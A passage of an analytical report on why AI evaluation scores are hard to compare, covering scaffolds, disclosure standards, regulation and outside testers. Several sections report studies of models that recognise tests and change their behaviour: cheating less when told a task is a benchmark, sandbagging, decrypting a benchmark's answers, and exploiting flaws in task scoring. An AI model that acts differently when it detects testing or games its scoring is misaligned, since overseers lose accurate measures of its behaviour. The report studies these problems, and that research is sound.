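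A developer can also leave a margin by acting before a score reaches the dangerous level. Nelson could work out the safety factor in film speeds from meters, cameras and negatives. The margin for elicitation is harder to set because it depends on techniques that don't exist yet. Testers could still get a rough idea of it by trying new scaffolds on old models.

The best available setup may not suit a behaviour test. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network agree that testers should decide whether to test best-case performance or expected real-world use based on their objective. How much effort to put into elicitation remains an open question.

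### How scaffolds changed measured safety

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether behaviour scores hold up when the setup changes. The study ran six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, common misconceptions, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds:

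- ReAct, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results

Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers. The average share of safe answers was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% in map-reduce. These averages hide large differences between models. The following rates come from adding the reported changes to each model's direct score:

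| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% |

Opus came first in every setup, but its lead over the next model shrank from 11.8 points to 1.8. Llama ranked last with direct questions but second in map-reduce, moving from 3.2 points behind DeepSeek to 12.8 points ahead. That shift is far larger than chance would explain, although some of the smaller changes in ranking could be due to chance.

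The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 89.6% with direct questions, but on only three of the four benchmarks. Gringras had to discard its 2,000 sycophancy answers because they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores were lowest on the sycophancy benchmark, so leaving it out inflates Gemini's average.

Much of the fall under map-reduce may come from the test rather than the models. Three of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of runs, only 8 of 423 prompts for the separate parts contained any sign of them. When Gringras put the options back on 200 questions, Opus recovered 91% of its loss and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, but Llama recovered nothing. Someone who deployed a model in this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but the results don't show that the scaffold weakened the model's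 values.

The form of the question could also change the ranking. On 70 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time and Opus 42%. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, GPT-5.2 scored 60% and Opus 75%. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others, so the reversal could come from the wording, the marking or both.

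Even the multi-agent scaffold, which was designed for safety, had mixed effects. On bias questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. Where the passage does contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, probably because the scaffold's critic made the models too reluctant to commit to an answer. A tester who used only the first kind of question would have concluded that the scaffold improved accuracy.

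Gringras also estimated how reliably a combined safety score would rank the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, but the plausible range, from 0 to 0.879, is too wide to show whether a combined score is useless or quite good. An earlier summary on Gringras's website gave the figure as 0.000 and included the overstated claim that rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks. Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, which could have favoured it, but map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points when Gringras left Opus out. It makes sense to test a model in the setup in which people will use it. A company that sells access to a model can't test every customer's scaffold, but it can test several common ones.

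### When a model recognises the test

Film responds to a given exposure the same way in a laboratory as in a camera, but an AI model may detect signs that it is being tested and respond to them.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect answers would score 1. A score of 0.89 means that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use 89% of the time. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

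Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The figures also depend on the test conditions. A set of questions chosen for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08, and every model rated records of real use as more genuine when Claude models had written them than when others had.

Counting how often models mention being tested gives a much lower figure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied distinguished tests from ordinary conversations to some extent. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test gave no sign of this. The paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too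 often for the results to be reliable.

Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped one of its choices. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't adjust the safety results for the effect.

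*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's real purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. Models may therefore fail some safety tests because they misunderstand what the tester wants.

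peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a different pattern in a quick, tentative experiment. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line doubled the gap between the two models from 23 points to 46.

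A model could deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires either elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified a public test of web research and decrypted the test's encrypted answers.

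Fixing and publishing the whole test makes it easy for laboratories to repeat, but also easier for models to recognise. Comparisons between models might still be valid if every model recognised the test equally well and reacted in the same way. The Fable results suggest that models don't all do this, so two laboratories could follow identical instructions and still get a misleading comparison.

### Keeping tests secret and making them realistic

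One response is to use tasks that developers have kept out of training and off the internet, so that a model can't look up or remember the answers. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. Astra still refused at high rates, which is evidence that it had learned more than how to handle familiar attacks.

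But a secret task can still look like a test. On an unfinished benchmark of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for the next-best model. However, Fable did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw. One task is weak evidence, but the result fits the suspicion that Fable recognises tasks designed to tempt it, even new ones.

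*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes filtering training data to remove details of tests and monitoring. Cam admits the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. If the filtering worked, developers could publish their methods with less risk of the next model learning them, though every developer would have to filter its data.

Developers can also base tests on real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with the previous model. This is probably closer to everyday use than invented dilemmas are, but outsiders can't repeat it because the tasks are private. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

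Another difficulty with replaying real conversations is that the earlier replies come from another model, even if a tester removes the end of the conversation and lets a new model continue it. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end, but conversations from different model families still differed. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, though these may be scarce before that model is released.

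Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a team trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside testers usually can't do this with the leading commercial models.

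Testers could run a fixed public test alongside a private, realistic one that measures the same behaviour, and publish the gap between each model's two scores. OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap between its safety tests and real use. If two models had similar gaps, readers could trust a comparison of their public scores more. If the gaps differed widely, the private scores would probably be the better guide, even though fewer people could check them.

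## Standards for disclosing how a test was run

Readers of a private test depend on what the tester reports, but public tests can be almost as hard to interpret. Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what appeared to be the same model. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) say they spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and could not decide which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the version label on the official scaffold had since been moved to different code.

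Several groups have responded with lists of what a tester should disclose. The lists vary in how much they cover, and very few published scores come close to meeting any of them.

### What the proposals ask for

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving more detail. The criterion on elicitation asks for the following:

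| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A brief description | How the testers designed them, with examples if possible |
| Sampling | The strategy, such as taking the best of several answers | Also the parameters, such as temperature |
| Tools and scaffold | Whether the model had any and, for agents, an outline of both | The same in much more detail |
| Token and time limits | Nothing | The maximum allowed |
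| Extra training for the test | A description | Also the data used |

So a developer can get half credit without giving a token limit. That seems too lenient, since McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the usual 64,000 tokens raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by about 12 points.

Other criteria cover the exact version of the model, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. A developer should also report results under different conditions, such as with and without certain tools, or state that it ran no such tests. STREAM counts only what appears in the model report, so that readers don't have to assemble the method from several documents.

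Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own list has five fields and is stricter about software. A tester who only names the agent's environment gets partial credit, because the same name can later refer to different software. Full credit requires a digest, a number calculated from the software's contents that changes if the software changes.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format instead of a checklist. Each file has fields for who ran the test, the model tested, the provider used to access it, the settings, and how the score was calculated. It can also link to the model's answer to every question. The format accepts incomplete records, because most existing results would otherwise be excluded, and it marks unknown settings as missing instead of assuming a default.

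*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these files with information about benchmarks and models on a public website. The site warns readers when a result is reported without the temperature or the maximum length of the model's output. For agents, it also checks for the scaffold, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. *Evaluation Cards* includes temperature and token limits in the minimum, whereas STREAM treats them as extra detail.

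### What testers leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote them. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

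None of the three gave full details of elicitation. But 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison were partly met by at least one of them, so each company could have improved its report considerably by copying the others. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, which might have made them strict or lenient, though they sent their scores to the companies for comment before publishing.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi applied their five fields to twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and the other four are older tests with a single answer to each question. A field scores 1 if the paper discloses it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it doesn't. The averages were:

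| Field | What the paper should state | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset of tasks and grading software | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | Model, provider or software, sampling, attempts and date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | The number of each kind, by task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
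| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported the cost of running the models or gave a digest for the environment. The original SWE-bench paper scored only 0.20. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, which suggests the writers mostly hadn't thought to record these details.

The difference between 0.38 and 0.66 is less reliable than the individual gaps. One auditor did all the scoring, and the treatment of cost looks uneven. The paper on MBPP, an older benchmark, got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while the SWE-bench paper got none, although it also reported training time. Removing the harness field would slightly lower the agent papers' average, to 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this field pulls the average down. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well developers now describe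 their own runs.

The much larger collection behind Evaluation Cards covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the combinations for agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

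For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection has results from both the developer and an outside tester. The outside testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. Some of this gap may arise because contributors copy many results from leaderboards, and a setting that a developer explained in a footnote can easily get lost. Temperature is also less informative for models whose users can't change it. But a reader who relies on the leaderboard lacks these settings regardless of who omitted them.

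Batzner and colleagues' larger collection, which covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, shows that people record what they need to put a score in a table, but often nothing that would help someone else repeat the test. When they gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, every entry named the model and 96% linked to the benchmark, while temperature and the output limit were each reported in 23%. When they counted every entry equally, 98% did not identify the company or service running the model.

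### Official guidance and legal duties

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises testers to keep complete logs, state whether safeguards were on, and record every change they made while improving their prompts. They should also improve the prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions to improve prompts and 20 to 30% to report results.

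This advice covers method as well as disclosure, but it doesn't set a prompt, a temperature or a token budget. The guide also excludes tests of agents from its scope, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. For scaffolds, it refers readers to other documents, including the draft NIST published in January 2026.

NIST's draft covers agents, though NIST calls the practices in it preliminary. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a goal of evaluation alongside accuracy. The comment period closed in March 2026, and the international network was still referring to the draft in July. Following the draft is voluntary, so two testers can still use different scaffolds and token budgets.

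NIST has since extended its work to other kinds of test. In August it published a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on what ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) calls "one-size-fits-all tests". The resulting tests may be more useful to each organisation but will probably be less comparable. In November NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

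A separate NIST project could lead to formal standards. NIST is writing "zero drafts" on testing and on documenting models and data. It plans to submit these drafts to standards organisations, which will probably change them before adopting anything. The film standards went through committees in much the same way.

Canada's institute gives broader advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government's department for innovation and industry. The document asks testers to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflict of interest. Its advice is also voluntary, and covers human judges and tests of misuse as well as automated benchmarks. The network's members haven't settled how strict a reporting template should be. The AI Security Institute lists this as an open question, along with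 what information testers should share.

Legal duties are less specific. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date protocols and tools, but it doesn't set out a test. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which contains detailed commitments. The international network notes that the Code's third appendix requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test. A developer could meet those requirements with its own scaffold and token budget.

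The Code's reports also go to the EU's AI Office, but companies need to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to deal with the risks. An official might therefore be able to compare two developers' methods in detail when the public can't. METR (2025) has released a public-domain template for a company safety framework, with sections on evaluation standards and the contents of these reports.

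California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The requirement is binding, but a summary can satisfy it without stating the temperature or token limit used in a test. In June 2025, New York legislators had passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

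None of these documents prescribes test conditions as the film standard did for the developer, the temperature and the contrast. The US government may have something closer, but it is hard to tell because the details are not public. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not released the framework, its metrics or a starting date. Tests under a confidential framework could be comparable for the officials who see them, but everyone else would have to take the comparison on trust.

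### Why knowing the conditions isn't enough

If every developer earned full credit under STREAM, readers would know much more about each score, but they still couldn't compare two scores from different conditions unless they could convert one into the other or somebody ran the test again.

Scores calculated under different rules can sometimes be converted. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give two figures for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. The total error is identical, but one program averages it over tokens and the other over words. The figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, and raising 5.47 to the power of 1.28 gives roughly 8.8. They differ only in units, so a reader who knows both rules and the number of tokens and words can convert one to the other.

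A difference in question format is harder to correct for. OpenAI's o3 report included a virology test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, and disclosed that the models had to choose a single answer to each question. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify all the correct answers. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues use the case to argue that developers should explain how a change to a test might affect its results. Such an explanation would have been useful, but it could not have supplied the new scores, which SecureBio could get only by testing the models in the harder format.

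Re-running a test can also fail to reproduce the original, even with a shared recipe. Batzner and colleagues repeated three models' runs on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and compared the scores question by question:

- On one benchmark they couldn't compare anything, because a change in the order of the data had led the same recipe to select different examples.
- On another, a model called Pythia had left every answer blank in the official run and scored zero. In the new run it gave answers, though few were right.
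- On a test of facts, about 92% of the individual scores matched, which is consistent with random variation in the models' answers.

Pythia's official score of zero came from a fault in how the model was run. The saved answers revealed this fault, which nobody could have found in a list of temperatures and token limits. Batzner and colleagues caution that their format can expose a mismatch without always identifying the cause, particularly when nobody recorded how the model was served.

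These were simple questions with one reply each. Repeating a current agent test is much harder, because the company may have withdrawn the model or given its name to a newer version without announcing it. The scaffold may also be unavailable. Google used an internal version of its Antigravity scaffold, which outsiders can't buy as a photographer could buy the film developer assumed by a rating in Weston's chart. Cost is another obstacle, since Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not including the extra cost of agents.

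The alternative is to estimate the effect of the conditions statistically. Suppose one laboratory reports 60% for model A in its own scaffold, and another reports 65% for model B in a different one. These results alone don't show how much of the 5-point gap comes from the scaffold, because each model was tested in only one scaffold. Suppose a third model, C, scored 50% in A's scaffold and 58% in B's. If B's scaffold helps every model by 8 points, A would score 68% in it and beat B by 3 points.

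A scaffold's effect on scores can depend on the model. In the GAIA experiment, the same change of scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 2. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST has shown that a more elaborate statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current techniques. But no statistical method can show how a model would have behaved in a scaffold if the data include no runs of that model or a similar one in it.

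### What disclosure is still good for

Moghadasi and Ghaderi would accept most of this. They call disclosure necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy result, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a badly designed test can fully meet their standard. The case for disclosure has to rest on its other benefits, some of which are large.

The most immediate benefit of disclosing how a test was run is that it can stop people from drawing a false conclusion. LLaMA 65B had two published scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge: 63.7 and 48.8. A reader who saw only the numbers might have suspected a mistake or a dishonest report, but the difference came from the evaluation software. Knowing this doesn't establish which score is better, but it does show that neither should be listed beside another model's score from different software.

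Such conflicts may be common, but they are hard to notice. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The rate among all scores could be lower, because people are probably more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the result.

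Shared records can also reveal an interaction between model and scaffold without a new test. Using published results on CORE-Bench Hard, Batzner and colleagues found that the Claude Code scaffold was cheaper than the CORE-Agent scaffold with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it raised one model's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's. Someone choosing a scaffold could use that finding immediately, and a researcher would know which comparison was worth testing under controlled conditions.

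STREAM's criterion on alternative conditions goes furthest towards comparability. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an invented model that scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% with the scaffolding, more resources and the best of five attempts. If another developer published a score for one of these setups, readers could compare the two models under the same conditions. But under STREAM, developers choose their own alternatives, and a developer that tried none can still earn full credit by explaining why. If every developer were asked to include one agreed setup among the alternatives, they would need some extra computation but could still report their best result.

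### Reasons to withhold details

The most serious reason to withhold details is the risk of misuse. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon, including the prompts that defeated its safeguards, would be instructions for doing it again. Canada's institute recommends giving such details only to the model's developer or to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and giving the public a description that doesn't let readers infer the method.

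Test questions need protection for a different reason: once they are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Canada's institute thinks testers must hold back a large proportion of the questions, because a developer can use the published ones to generate many similar examples for training. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question carries little risk and lets readers learn a lot about the difficulty of a private test. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without making clear whether they required planning or recalling facts.

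Developers may also regard their prompts and scaffolds as trade secrets. A company that has worked on a scaffold for months has a fair reason not to give it to competitors, and California's law allows it to redact trade secrets from its published reports. Redaction also makes it easier to hide a weak test, since readers can't tell whether details were removed to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

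STREAM uses attestation to address all of these concerns. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, which then publishes a statement about them. This could give readers good reason to believe the testers made a serious effort. But it helps readers compare two models only if the same third party has seen both developers' methods and is willing to say how they differ. I expect developers to resist such a comparison more than a general statement that the work was rigorous.

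Canada's institute warns that rigid standards could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A developer could fill in every field of a form with vague text, which is why McCaslin and colleagues replaced general questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key.

But these objections apply to only a small part of what is missing. Publishing a temperature, a token limit, the number of attempts or the date of a run wouldn't help anyone build a weapon and would reveal very little to a competitor. Software can record most of these details automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two open-source agent programs to save the settings to a file at the end of every run. A benchmark's organisers could require that file with each score they accept and print the main settings beside the result.

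## Running every model under the same outside test

The surest way to compare two models is for one tester to run both under the same conditions, as Weston did with film in the 1930s. Several organisations now test AI models this way, and some of their scores are far below the developers' own.

### Which model is better, and how good is it?

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing a test setup based on the claim the result should support. To support the claim that one model outperforms another, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user might reasonably have.

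A controlled comparison can understate what both models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's hacking tests when the scaffold summarized the earlier part of a long attempt, keeping the relevant details. A test in a tuned setup comes closer to the model's best, but if each model has its own scaffold, the test compares two complete systems rather than the models alone. OpenAI wants testers to label such results as system comparisons.

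OpenAI cites METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete as an example of a well-run fixed setup. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds for all the estimates it reports together, and it retested models after changing its tasks and software. But METR still has to check how the models succeeded. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers stopped counting successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring.

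OpenAI suggests using its own scaffold, Codex CLI, for controlled comparisons of coding agents. The code is public, but Anthropic or Google could reasonably object to having its models ranked using a competitor's product.

### Publishing both scores

A developer could give an outside auditor access to a new model at least a week before release. The auditor would test it in a standard setup, and also in the developer's own scaffold if the developer wanted, then publish the scores at launch.

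ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of reasoning tests, has already published a pair of scores like this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The two scores came out on the same day, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The higher score alone would make readers think the test was practically solved, and the lower one alone would make them badly underestimate what people could do with the model.

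Two scores still don't separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Suppose model A scores 60% in the standard setup and 85% in its developer's, while model B scores 65% and 75%. Someone buying a finished product should prefer A, and someone building their own software has some reason to prefer B. But A's scaffold might have raised B's score just as much if someone had run B in it. For the same reason, Constantin's headline is too strong. ARC Prize would have to run other companies' models in OpenAI's scaffold to find out how much the scaffold contributed by itself.

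### How testers fix the conditions

"The same conditions" can mean the same settings or the same rule for choosing them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes both. On the firm's test of office work, every model gets the same scaffold, up to 500 turns and no internet access. But reasoning models run at a temperature of 0.6 unless the developer recommends another. Each can also write as much as its developer allows, so two models can have very different output limits under the same rule.

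The research institute Epoch AI gives models a simple loop with a command line and two editing tools, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* sets a limit of 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread ones, and the scaffold shows the model how much remains. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers, so its subset differs from OpenAI's 477 and Anthropic's 489. It also publishes some results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex.

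In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. The models had not changed, so comparing an old score with a new one would have been as misleading as comparing the speeds on film boxes from before and after the 1960 revision. Epoch gave the new test a new version number, reran the most important models and left the old results off its main graph.

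The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run from Princeton University, tests models in shared scaffolds across many benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts in total. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's tester within NIST, runs most of its agent tests in one ReAct scaffold. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its unusual way of counting tokens. Output tokens count in full, distinct input tokens count 23%, and every input token, including repeats, counts another 2%. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens and reads the same 100,000 tokens 40 times therefore uses 50,000 + 23,000 + 80,000 = 153,000 weighted tokens, whereas a plain count would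 give 4.05 million. The weights make the token limit less severe for agents that reread a long history, but CAISI could have chosen other weights, which would favour different models.

### When the developer's score is higher

Some developers' scores have been far higher than an outside tester's for a model of the same name:

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|
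| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| o3-mini at high effort, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% |

OpenAI announced its o3 result in December 2024, and Epoch published its own in April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Dataconomy gives two likely reasons why Epoch's score was lower: OpenAI had used much more computation, and the o3 it later released was a different version, tuned for use in products. OpenAI had also published a lower score that roughly matched Epoch's, but the higher one was better known.

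OpenAI had let o3-mini use a Python tool. In a comment quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have had a better scaffold, more computation or a different set of questions, but said it lacked "full insight into their methods". Chance is unlikely to explain the Claude result, because Epoch AI averaged 16 runs. It blames differences in settings but doesn't know which ones.

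These cases may not be typical. Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond scores with published ones for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, and found no significant differences. GPT-5 scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% according to Epoch. The published score was higher for six of the eight models, but always by less than 3 points. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small exaggeration, but not one as large as o3's. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions and needs no scaffold, which probably explains much of the agreement. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

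A developer can also publish accurate scores that flatter its model. DeepSeek's published results suggested that its V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. It had reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so the disagreement came largely from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with a Chinese rival, but it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which left it less room to pick unfavourable tests.

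Outside testers make mistakes too. In 2025 Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A" on multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder, this raised its index for Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50. The old rule was the same for every model, yet it lowered Scout's score much more than Maverick's.

Testers also depend on the companies that serve the models. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. Errors like this are most common when a model is new, which is also when people most want its scores.

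### Closed and open divisions in MLPerf

AI companies already accept common tests for computing speed. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and software can run AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes two divisions that companies can enter. In the closed division, which is for direct comparisons, everyone must use the same AI model. In the open division, a company may retrain the model or substitute another. AIwire (2025) adds that the specification fixes the input data, its preparation and the accuracy the system must reach. Companies in the closed division can still improve their hardware and software, since that is what the test compares.

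Direct competitors take part in MLPerf. insideHPC's *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2024) reports that 22 organisations, including all four companies in its title, submitted 964 results in one round.

Companies run the MLPerf tests themselves, so MLPerf isn't an outside test the way HAL is. To check the results, MLCommons requires logs and source code, has rules for compliance testing, and puts a committee in charge of the review. It sometimes changes or cancels results after publication and records these changes in a public log.

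MLPerf also restricts what companies can say about their results. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, they may compare a result only with others from compatible versions of the same test, and must state any difference in division. A chart that compared one AI developer's 477-task score with another's 500-task score would probably break a rule like this.

Another useful rule lets a company enter a product that is not yet on sale as a "preview", but the system must qualify as available in the next round. If OpenAI had announced o3's FrontierMath score under such a rule, it would have had to label the model a preview and later report a result for a system people could use.

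The division labels may make some entries look less comparable than they are. AMD wrote that its open-division entries in a 2025 round had met all the requirements of the closed division.

A closed division would be harder to define for AI models. MLPerf can hold the model constant because it tests the machine that runs the model. An evaluation compares the models themselves, so the obvious thing to hold constant is the scaffold, but developers increasingly design models and scaffolds together.

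### A common scaffold can favour one model

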